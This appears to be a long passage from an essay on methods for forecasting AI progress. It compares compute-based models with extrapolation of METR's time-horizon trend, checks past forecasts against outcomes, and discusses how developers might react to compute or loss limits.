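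They call the evidence consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it comes from only two families and some flattening remains. The 30 points are also weaker evidence than 30 independent points would be, since the same few models appear on several benchmarks. When they allowed γ to fall as compute rises, the fit improved slightly, to 97.2 per cent. The comparison tests only the relation between effective compute and the horizon, not whether experiments improve algorithms, which accounts for the rest of the coefficient.

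### A slowdown in compute

Suppose the horizon is 5 hours and has been doubling every 7 months. Extrapolating that trend for four years gives 6.9 doublings and a horizon of about 580 hours, or three and a half working months. If compute growth halves at the start of that period, the compute-chain model allows half as many doublings, and the horizon reaches about 54 hours, or a little over a working week. If compute stays on its trend, the fraction in the forecasting equation cancels and the model also gives 580 hours. The two methods would therefore make the same forecast during steady growth, whichever was right about the cause.

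Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI, which has the longest record of both compute and horizons. They estimated its past spending from tax filings and other data, then converted dollars into computation, partly by guessing which chips OpenAI had used and how heavily. For future spending, they used press reports of OpenAI's own projections to 2030 and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–30 rate.

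In these projections, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028, and then its growth slows. A 50 per cent horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80 per cent horizon of one month arrives seven years later than the trend implies. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress towards them happens after growth slows. If γ falls as compute rises, the delays lengthen further, and a horizon of one week arrives seven years late instead of two.

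### Which links are structural

Whitfill and colleagues' model contains several of the kinds of equation that Koopmans distinguished, and one number that fits none of them.

| Link | Kind of relation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute equals compute times algorithmic efficiency | Definition | Convention |
| The horizon is a power of effective compute | Technical law | Two model families and the past trend |
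| Experiments improve algorithms, with diminishing returns | Technical law in form, partly behaviour | Borrowed from growth economics |
| Training and experiments keep constant shares of compute | Behavioural assumption | Judged plausible |
| Future compute | Exogenous input | OpenAI's projections |
| Horizon growth per unit of compute growth | Fitted ratio | OpenAI's record, 2018–2025 |

Some efficiency gains improve only particular abilities or stop working at larger scales, so multiplying A and C far beyond the range of past data may overstate effective compute.

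The power law is the most autonomous link, since the Llama and Qwen comparison could test it separately. But it relates compute to a score on METR's tasks, and Whitfill and colleagues advise caution about applying their estimate to other systems.

The assumption about shares could be wrong without changing the forecast much. Suppose a developer that spends 10 per cent of its compute on training and 90 per cent on experiments moves to 20 and 80. With γ at 0.454 and λ/β at 0.95, an estimate for OpenAI, the larger training run raises the horizon by 37 per cent and the reduction in experiments eventually lowers it by 5 per cent. The net gain of 30 per cent equals less than three months of growth at the old rate.

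Whitfill and colleagues also tested how much leaving out human researchers affects their forecast. If researchers do about two thirds of the work of improving algorithms, and their number keeps growing while compute growth halves, horizon growth falls by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The forecast barely changes, but the test assumes that the equation for algorithms is otherwise right.

### The shared-trend problem

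The fitted ratio assigns all of the horizon's growth to compute. Suppose instead that

g(Y) = a + c × g(R),

where a is growth that would have happened anyway, from better data, more researchers or accumulated experience. A horizon that doubles every 7 months doubles 1.71 times a year. If compute has doubled twice a year throughout, the record shows only that a + 2c = 1.71. An a of zero and a c of 0.86 fit exactly as well as an a of 1.71 and a c of zero. More years of the same steady growth would not help, just as more years of data could not help the economist choose between household equations.

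Compute-chain models and direct extrapolation give the same forecast until compute departs from its trend. The table shows their four-year forecasts, starting from 5 hours, if compute growth halves.

| Share of horizon growth that depends on compute | Horizon after four years |
|---|---|
| None | 580 hours |
| 54% (direct effect of training compute only) | 160 hours |
| 90% (researchers also contribute) | 68 hours |
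| All | 54 hours |

The 54 per cent comes from the Llama and Qwen comparison, which varied compute separately and so provides some information about cause. Whitfill and colleagues calculate from their estimate of γ that algorithms have become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year, it accounts for 54 per cent of the growth in effective compute. But their interval for algorithmic progress runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold a year. Over that range, the direct share goes from 69 down to 29 per cent, and the four-year forecast from about 110 up to 290 hours.

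Whether compute also drives the rest depends on the equation for algorithms, which nobody has tested in this way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that most of the measured gains came from innovations that help only at large scale, which suggests that compute contributes more than its direct share.

The same difficulty arises with older technologies. Engineers have two rules for falling costs. Under Wright's law, cost is a power function of the total number of units produced, while under the generalised form of Moore's law it falls by a constant percentage each year. The two rules predict the same path if total production grows exponentially. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues compared them on 62 technologies. Wright's law did slightly better, but the two were close because exponential growth in production is common.

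### Other compute-chain models

Earlier compute-chain models had no capability trend to work from, so Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report started from the human brain. According to CeSIA's *Forecasting*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, Cotra estimated how much computation the brain performs, then how much would be needed to train a neural network to match it, and then when somebody could afford that much. She used six anchors for the training requirement, from the computation a brain performs by adulthood to all the computation in evolutionary history, and gave each a weight.

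Cotra assumed that algorithmic efficiency would double every two to three years, that the price of compute would halve every two and a half, and that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 per cent of the largest economy's output. Together these assumptions make effective compute double about 1.3 times a year, so each factor of ten in the training requirement moves the date by about two and a half years. The anchors differ by many factors of ten, so the weights given to them largely determine the result. Cotra estimated a roughly even chance of transformative AI by the early to mid 2050s, and in 2022 she brought that date forward to about 2040. CeSIA describes the method as giving a soft upper bound on the date. The training requirement is based on an analogy with biology, and it is less structural than any link in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

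Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model kept this way of setting the requirement and added the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues exclude. It divides AI research into many tasks, which AI systems take over as effective compute grows, so each gain in capability speeds up the next. *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project's post introducing its own forecasts, reports that Davidson's settings originally put artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most kinds of work, in 2040. Epoch AI's GATE uses a similar method and gives 2034 with its central settings.

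The AI Futures Model combines the two approaches. Its builders extend METR's trend and guess what horizon an "automated coder", a system that could replace a project's entire programming staff, would need. They convert that horizon into an effective compute requirement, then simulate how compute, researchers and increasingly automated research would reach it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists compute-centred models and trend extrapolation as separate methods, but in this model the trend supplies one of the chain's most important numbers.

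AI Futures Project gives three reasons for not just extending the horizon trend. Growth in compute and staff may slow, which would bend the trend down. Automated research would bend it up. And a system that outperforms people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually rise faster than any exponential. The third reason is a matter of logic, and it does not establish when the trend starts to depart from an exponential. The forecast is nonetheless very sensitive to this departure. When one user set the model so that every doubling of the horizon takes the same increase in effective compute, the automated coder arrived only in 2042.

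Eli Lifland, one of the model's builders, ran it with his own settings and got a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder. He moved it to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of training data. The builders acknowledge that data support only some of the parameters and that the rest are intuitive guesses. They report a median three to five years later than their previous model's and attribute the difference more to changes in the model than to new evidence. Like the commercial forecasters of the 1960s, Lifland publishes a forecast that combines the model's output with his own judgment, although he records the adjustment.

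*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses two of these milestones to show how feedback can make extrapolation fail. Its capability index runs from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at a system that outperforms top experts in every field. Compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research, so compute growth alone doubles that pace once a year. As the index rises, research also speeds up by a factor of up to ten. The first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3. Extrapolating from the average pace of the first half would give another 15 months for the second, and extrapolating from the latest pace would give about 5. These figures follow from assumed values, so they illustrate how extrapolation could fail but are not evidence that it will.

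### The case for the straight line

A forum commenter on the AI Futures Model still preferred to extrapolate a straight line against time. The commenter agreed that the trend would break if investment stopped or if AI greatly sped up research, but expected the line to forecast better until then than a model that tried to allow for slower investment or easier doublings. As an example, the commenter thought that somebody in 1990 who forecast progress in computer chips from the industry's revenue and investment would have done worse than somebody who used Moore's law.

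Others asked why a moderate change in investment would not shift a trend somewhat if a large change would break it. One reply was that upward and downward influences on a trend often roughly cancel out. Another participant found that, up to 2010, chip progress tracked cumulative investment nearly as well as it tracked time. After 2010 investment would probably fit better, but perhaps only because companies invested less once progress had slowed. In that case, slower progress would have reduced investment, the reverse of what a compute-chain model assumes.

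The economic record supports the commenter's position, because forecasters often lost accuracy by adding inputs they could not predict. If a compute-chain forecaster expects compute growth to halve and it does not, the forecast is 54 hours when the outcome is 580. If growth does halve, the straight-line forecast is off by the same factor. On these figures, the compute-chain forecast is better only if the slowdown is more likely than not.

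However, the comparison with chips is weaker than it seems. According to CeSIA, the compute behind leading models has grown by a factor of about 4.2 a year since 2010, while hardware has improved by a factor of only about 1.35. The remaining growth, about threefold a year, must have come from using more chips for longer. Four more years at that rate would multiply hardware use more than ninetyfold. Growth in compute has to slow at some point for financial and physical reasons, and the straight line will then hold only if something else speeds up to compensate.

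For the next two years or so, the disagreement hardly affects the forecast, because OpenAI's projections keep compute near its trend until 2028. Direct extrapolation requires fewer guesses over that period. For the 2030s, or for any question that supposes a change in compute, a forecaster needs to estimate how much of the trend depends on compute. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters ask such conditional questions, for example how timelines would change under different levels of investment. They also want independent experts to test the compute-based models as rigorously as they test macroeconomic projections.

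### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Both methods also depend on having a measure to forecast. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025), then a researcher at Epoch AI, accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI already performs with some competence. He argues that it fails for tasks AI cannot do at all, because there is no trend to extend. A 2016 list of AI's important abilities did not include programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among the most prominent by 2025. He makes the same objection to economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise output by only 0.7 per cent over ten years, because the estimate counts only the tasks that present systems could take over.

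For such tasks, Erdil would base the forecast on a comparison with the human brain. Developers already have roughly the computing power and data that a person uses in a lifetime, so he thinks they lack only an algorithm as good as the brain's. He estimates that the compute needed to find one lies between what developers have already spent, at most about 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit on the useful computation in all of evolution. If every factor of ten in that range is equally likely, and cumulative compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the 15 factors of ten. That gives them a 20 per cent chance of finding the algorithm by then, which he halves to 10 per cent to allow for errors in the model.

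The argument against extrapolation is stronger than the argument for the alternative. An upper limit of 10^40 would raise the 20 per cent to 30 per cent, and the method does not determine how likely each part of the range is. This is also a compute-chain model, but it assumes a distribution where Whitfill and colleagues fit a ratio.

METR's measure partly escapes Erdil's objection because it places tasks that AI cannot yet do on the same scale as those it can. Extending the line from 5 hours to 580 means predicting success on projects that no system in the data could complete. This works if long projects are mostly more of the same work, but not if they require abilities that short tasks never test. Kwa and colleagues found that systems did worse on "messier" tasks than on tidy ones of the same length. The trend over time was similar for both, which is somewhat reassuring, but none of their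 tasks was longer than 30 hours.

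## AI forecasts checked against outcomes

Nobody has run Christ's full test on an AI forecasting model, which means giving the model the actual inputs and comparing its forecasts with those of naive rules. Researchers have instead scored a survey's forecasts, graded their own published scenario, and checked which numbers in an old compute-chain forecast were wrong. They rarely compared the forecasts with a naive rule, but they published enough figures to calculate how one would have scored.

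### A survey of forecasts for 2025

The closest thing to a forecast contest is a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Around the end of 2024, it asked 421 people to forecast several results for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how they did. The forecasts were unconditional because nobody supplied any inputs. The table also shows the error of a no-change rule, which assumes that the starting value will last all year. RE-Bench measures machine-learning research on a scale where a human expert scores 1. The other four benchmarks cover software repairs, hacking, computer use and mathematics.

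| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast's miss | No-change miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (%) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (%) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (%) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 0.7 | 16.7 |
| Revenue of three AI companies ($ billion a year) | 4.7 | 16 | 30.4 | 14.4 | 25.7 |
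| Americans naming technology as the top national problem (%) | 0.45 | 2 | 0.625 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

On the four benchmarks scored in per cent, the median forecast had an RMSE of 12 points, against 35 for the no-change rule, a ratio of 0.35. Few economic models have done as well against a naive forecast. But the no-change rule is unusually weak here, because the best score on a benchmark can only rise. Friedman's second rule, which predicts the same change as last year, would have been a better test, but several of these benchmarks were less than a year old. The result shows that the forecasters expected roughly the right amount of progress, but it doesn't show that they could beat a trend line. They did worst on Cybench, and Epoch AI thinks one cause was their failure to extrapolate the existing trend.

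The forecasters did worse on effects outside the benchmarks. They expected public concern to quadruple, and the no-change rule was much more accurate. Their revenue forecast was too low by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. The companies were actually earning about $6.4 billion a year at the end of 2024, and tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Many respondents also gave ranges they thought had an 80 per cent chance of containing the answer. Between 70 and 87 per cent of these ranges contained the benchmark results, but only 58 per cent contained the actual revenue.

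Epoch AI also divided the respondents by when they expected machines to outperform people at every task. Those who expected it by 2030 and those who expected it later forecast the benchmark results about equally well. A year of accurate forecasts therefore did little to show which group was right about the longer run.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks. A no-change rule would have been even further off, since it assumes no progress. The institute's survey may differ from AI Digest's because AI Digest recruited mainly from its own followers, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2030.

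### How the builders of AI 2027 graded it

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Its predictions for 2025 were also unconditional. The project's own *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

They calculated this figure by averaging the predictions within each category and then across categories, because 7 of the 15 were about compute. If every prediction counts equally instead, the mean pace is 75 per cent and the median is 84 per cent.

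The time-horizon prediction has two grades because the published graph contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the underlying model, but 0.66 times as fast as the trajectory shown in the graph.

AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 per cent, so the scenario missed by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no change would have missed by 2.5. The scenario did far better on OpenAI's revenue, predicting $18 billion a year when the outcome was about $20 billion. Revenue was about $5.5 billion a year at the end of 2024, so a forecast of no change would have missed by about $14.5 billion.

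The forecasters then used the grade to correct their forecast. At 65 per cent of the original pace, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved the transition to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

### The wrong number in biological anchors

Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report forecast growth in several inputs and used them to derive a date for transformative AI. That date has not arrived, so only the input forecasts can be checked. Scott Alexander checked them in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, using John Crox's report card on Davidson's later version of the model.

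Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would become cheaper. Their large mistake was on algorithms, which they expected to become 30 per cent more efficient each year, when the actual gain was about 200 per cent. They also left out the growing length of training runs, a smaller error. As a result, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap between those rates, measured in logarithms.

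An error in a growth rate compounds over time. Alexander describes the model as covering about twelve orders of magnitude of compute, which takes 22 years at the forecast growth rate and 12 at the actual one. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its forecast date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander counts this in favour of the method because correcting the inputs produces a forecast close to present opinion, but present opinion is not an outcome. The 2030 date is a conditional forecast that cannot be checked yet, so the exercise tests the inputs but not the link from compute to capability.

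Extending the past trend would have forecast algorithmic progress better than Cotra did, though not well. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 system, had halved every 16 months, equivalent to efficiency gains of 68 per cent a year. Cotra slowed this to one halving every two to three years, because researchers had been working directly on a narrow benchmark and might progress more slowly on a transformative system. Later research found that algorithmic progress can look ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. With the unadjusted trend, the twelve factors of ten would have taken about 18 years.

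Readers disagreed about what the error shows. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that social pressure had helped determine the conclusion, and that other parameters would have been different if this one had been right. Alexander replied that Cotra had almost no other study to use. The commenter answered that Cotra's 2022 update had moved the date earlier through about five changes, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress, so the model could have given other answers. Nobody can settle this afterwards, which is a reason to record the inputs and the forecast before anyone knows the result.

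Another critique, *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors*, attributes the recent acceleration to test-time compute, the computing power an AI model uses while working on an answer. If this is right, some of the progress came from an input missing from Cotra's model, and correcting its training inputs gives a plausible date partly by luck.

Later forecasters had better data. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* assumed that effective compute would grow about tenfold a year, with half of that growth, in logarithms, coming from algorithms. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) cites an audit that found this pace "roughly supported", though individual models were up to a factor of three above or below it. A naive extrapolation of the existing trend would have scored about as well, because Aschenbrenner's assumption was close to one.

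### OpenAI's plans and the fixed ratio

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI spending plans that the news site The Information reported in September 2025. Those plans depart from the old trend only around 2028, so the forecast cannot yet be distinguished from a straight line. An error in the plans would carry through to the forecast. For example, a horizon of 5 hours that doubles every 7 months would reach one working month after 47 months if compute growth halves after two years, but after 35 months if OpenAI raises its plans and the slowdown comes a year later. The model's equations are the same in both cases, so a miss of that kind would be an error in the input.

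The first evidence against the equations themselves came from METR's 11-week investigation of research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. METR published the results on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the company's scores on a general capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research.

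This is a rough conditional test of Whitfill and colleagues' fixed ratio. If compute growth did not speed up, both the ratio and a straight-line extrapolation imply that capability growth should not have either, so both would have predicted only about half of the gain. Whitfill and colleagues had warned that their model would stop working if AI began to speed up research without more compute, which is how METR explains the faster growth.

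The test has several weaknesses. It covers only one company and uses that company's own version of the index. METR's statement concerns training compute, while the model also counts compute for experiments. The estimate also depends on unreleased models. TheZvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by the old rate of progress. TheZvi adds that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. A forecaster who allowed for the feedback could therefore correctly predict a speed-up and still miss most of its size.

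### METR's line after 2025

A trend line needs only a date as input, so its forecasts are always unconditional. When Kwa and colleagues published their trend line, AI models' time horizon was doubling about every seven months. METR then changed its tasks, and its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives about four months.

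The original doubling time of seven months was too long. Extrapolating at that rate from the 110 minutes measured for o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, gives 4.9 hours for February 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, measured about 12 hours, which is 2.4 times the seven-month forecast and 6.5 times a no-change forecast. The 143-day doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2024 alone gives 7.7 hours, the closest of the three. Part of the error comes from the new tasks, which raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent. A similar revision to o3 would raise the seven-month forecast to 7.6 hours.

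A test on one set of tasks avoids that problem but has another. The measurements below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), which summarizes METR's data file. The forecasts start from Claude Opus 4.5, released about ten weeks before Opus 4.6.

| Forecast for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Doubling every 207 days | 6.3 hours | 63 minutes |
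| Doubling every 89 days | 8.7 hours | 87 minutes |
| Measured | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| 95% interval of the measurement | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 27 to 170 minutes |

The faster rate is closer to the outcome for the 50 per cent horizon (tasks that the system completes half the time), and the slower rate is closer for the 80 per cent horizon. The intervals are so wide that they exclude only the no-change forecast of the 50 per cent horizon.

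The capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* provides a second record. Epoch AI's researchers extrapolated its trend from September 2024, just before developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The extrapolation slightly underestimated progress over the next year. A forecast of no change would have been much less accurate, because the best earlier model listed in the paper scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a difference of about a year and a half of average progress. The test was pseudo out-of-sample because the scale itself depends on later benchmark results.

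The researchers also looked for a break in the trend and found one in April 2024. Progress sped up from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95, just short of the doubling they had set as the threshold for an alarm. In simulations without any acceleration, their method raised an alarm 38 per cent of the time. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one from 50 per cent to only 72 per cent. METR's separate data also show a break in 2024, which strengthens the case for one, although the two measures cover some of the same models.

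### A projected plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania drew the opposite conclusion from METR's data. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster up to an inflection point and then levels off. They placed that point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared.

They also fitted a model in which a system's horizon is the product of its basic ability and its reasoning ability, each following its own sigmoid. Basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and they projected that reasoning ability would pass its own in June 2026. The resulting curve stays close to METR's until about July 2026 and then flattens.

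The simple sigmoid fitted past horizons far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was unfair, because METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon while their own fit used the horizon itself. The longest horizons dominate their squared error, so their curve follows the last few models closely.

The sigmoid forecast was too low. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which was June 2025 in this case. The best horizons then were about two hours, so the ceiling was roughly four hours. Opus 4.6's measured horizon was 12 hours. Allowing for METR's new tasks might raise the ceiling to about six hours, which is just inside the interval for Opus 4.6 but half the central estimate. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic released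 new models on the day the sigmoid paper appeared, and calls the paper debunked "in real time". That was premature, because one day's releases cannot show whether a trend will flatten in July.

Better evidence was available by November, when Newsroom America reported METR's finding that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, more than four months after the two-part curve should have begun to level off. Ge and colleagues had made their projection conditional on no new breakthrough, but they did not define one, so a defender could always say one had occurred. They also said they were not offering a rigorous forecast of their own. Even so, their model shows that the curve that best fits the past can be the worst guide to the next year, as Nelson found with the Federal Reserve's large model.

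### Moving yardsticks

All these tests rest on few observations. Ge and colleagues had 15 leading models, spanning nearly seven years. The models are also not independent, because developers build on earlier ones. AI Futures Project reports a common but unconfirmed guess that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 all continue the training of the same base model.

The measures also change during the forecast period. METR's new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, and some estimates for GPT-4 fell by more than a third. In the AI Digest survey, OpenAI supplied the starting score on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI measured the final one. The makers of OSWorld replaced most of its tasks during the year.

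*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, autumn 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long METR's tasks take people. The estimated doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

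*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* finds that tasks which take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks which take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. If AI improved steadily, its horizon would rise quickly to about 30 minutes and then more slowly. This may explain some of the apparent acceleration around 2024, but not the acceleration in Epoch AI's index, which does not use the time tasks take people.

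METR said in May 2026 that its tasks gave unreliable measurements above 16 hours, and in November it added longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

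A forecast can therefore be right about one kind of task and wrong about another. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's chart with OpenAI's figures for research tasks inside the company. The length of task that OpenAI's systems could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This is good evidence against using the extrapolations to predict real work, although four months is a short test. It doesn't show that they were wrong about scores on METR's own tasks, which is what they forecast.

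### What a fair contest would require

A fair contest would start with forecasts filed on fixed dates, for example every six months, of how well the best public model will perform one, two and three years later. Each entrant would deposit their data, code and any judgmental adjustments, which would prevent disputes like the one over AI 2027's graph. Because the dates would be fixed rather than tied to irregular model releases, forecasters could not choose a starting date that suits them.

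All entrants would forecast the same target, such as the 80 per cent horizon on a fixed set of tasks. If the organisers had to replace the tasks, they would run the old models on the new tasks and publish scores on both sets. The tasks would have to be hard enough to remain useful as models improve, which METR's experience suggests is the most difficult requirement. A second target from ordinary work, measured the same way throughout, would show whether the forecasts are informative about more than test scores.

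Errors in forecasts of AI time horizons are best measured in doublings, so a forecast of 5 hours misses an outcome of 10 hours by one doubling. The benchmarks would be a forecast of no change and a forecast of the same number of doublings as in the previous year. If a compute-chain model beats only the no-change benchmark, the result shows only that AI improved, which a straight-line extrapolation would also have predicted.

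The organisers would then score the inputs separately. Suppose a horizon is 5 hours and has been doubling every 7 months. A compute-chain forecaster expects compute growth to halve and predicts a horizon of 9 hours a year from now. Compute growth instead stays on trend, and the horizon reaches 24 hours. The published forecast misses by 1.4 doublings. With the actual compute, the same code gives 16 hours and misses by 0.55 doublings, so the other 0.86 came from the compute forecast. The "same as last year" rule also gives 16 hours, so the organisers can test whether the model's equations improve on the rule only in a year when compute leaves its trend.

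This step requires figures that companies do not publish. The AI Futures Project could only guess that no leading company completed a training run in 2025 much larger than the one for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and Whitfill and colleagues had to guess which chips OpenAI used. The contest would need audited totals from the developers or, failing that, estimates from an outside body that records every revision.

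It would also need several years. Over one year, a seven-month doubling time and a four-month one differ by 1.3 doublings, while METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 3.5 doublings wide. A single measurement that imprecise could not distinguish the two rules until about the third year. Averaging over several models and more tasks would shorten this time, but only to the extent that their errors are independent.

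## Policy changes and the reactions of AI developers

Comparing forecasts filed in advance would show which method predicts better while AI developers behave much as they have. But a government considering a limit on computing power needs to know whether the relations in a compute-chain model would still hold under the limit. Lucas's critique would apply to AI if the people who build and pay for AI systems would respond to a new policy in ways that change those relations.

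Developers decide how to divide compute between training and experiments, which algorithms to work on and which benchmarks to pursue. Investors decide how much compute developers can afford. Chip suppliers set prices and design products around government rules, and governments react to what AI systems do. All of them take expectations into account. A developer that expects a limit on compute to end in two months will keep its staff and use the time for other work, whereas one that expects it to last has reason to hire people who can do more with less compute. Lucas made the same distinction between a temporary tax surcharge and a permanent one.

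People can also react before a policy begins. In 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese technology companies had ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips because they feared that the United States would tighten its export controls. Compute purchases in 2023 therefore partly reflected the rules that buyers expected in 2024.

### Which relations are likely to hold

The links in a compute-chain model differ in how exposed they are to such reactions:

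| Relation | Who could shift it | Would it survive a new policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss against compute, with a fixed training recipe | Nobody, until developers change the recipe | Very likely |
| Computing power per dollar | Chip suppliers, through prices and designs | Partly |
| Time horizon against effective compute | Developers, by training for different tasks | Partly |
| Rate of algorithmic progress | Developers short of compute, and AI systems that do research | Doubtful |
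| Split between training and experiments | Developers, within months | Unlikely |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, or piece of text, so lower is better. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models of different sizes and fitted this equation, a scaling law:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimates a language model's loss as 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.94. Doubling both takes four times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.89. A ban on chip sales would make the larger run more expensive, but it would not change the exponents 0.34 and 0.28. This makes the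 formula the closest thing in AI to the laws of friction in Haavelmo's example of a car, which hold even when other parts of the car change.

However, the law holds only for a given training recipe. Two years earlier, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had fitted similar curves and concluded that developers with more compute should increase the size of the model much faster than the amount of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at the same rate, and attributed part of the disagreement to how each group had adjusted its training settings to the length of the run.

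The rate of algorithmic progress is not based on a comparable experiment. It reflects what researchers chose to work on, given the price of compute and the competition at the time. In this way it resembles the household spending equation that Lucas criticised, which combined people's preferences with their expectations. A developer with plenty of chips may not bother with an improvement that saves a tenth of them.

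A change in the slope of a trend over time therefore need not mean that a scaling law has failed. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of OpenAI's own code that he says the models had not trained on. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, use figures for 13 models to show that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's models began to produce major results in mathematics at a loss of 0.76. Getting from there to Pachocki's range would take over three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

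Pachocki attributes the bend mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to AI systems doing research. Both the recipes and the amount of compute changed, so each recipe's scaling law could have stayed the same. The size of the bend is uncertain. The slope after the bend is based on less than a year of models, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects doubts about the chart, including that models may divide text into tokens differently, which would make their losses hard to compare.

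### When a measure becomes a limit

Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on loss and other measurements, until people can monitor AI systems better. Lucas's argument applies most directly to this kind of policy. The past relation between loss and capability comes from years when developers wanted to improve both. Under a limit on loss, a developer could stop just short of it and work on raising capability in other ways. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step, greatly increases capability without reducing loss. Models at the limit would then be more capable than the past relation implied.

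According to Goodhart's law, a statistical regularity tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. The economist Charles Goodhart made this observation in the 1970s, when he was writing about British targets for the money supply.

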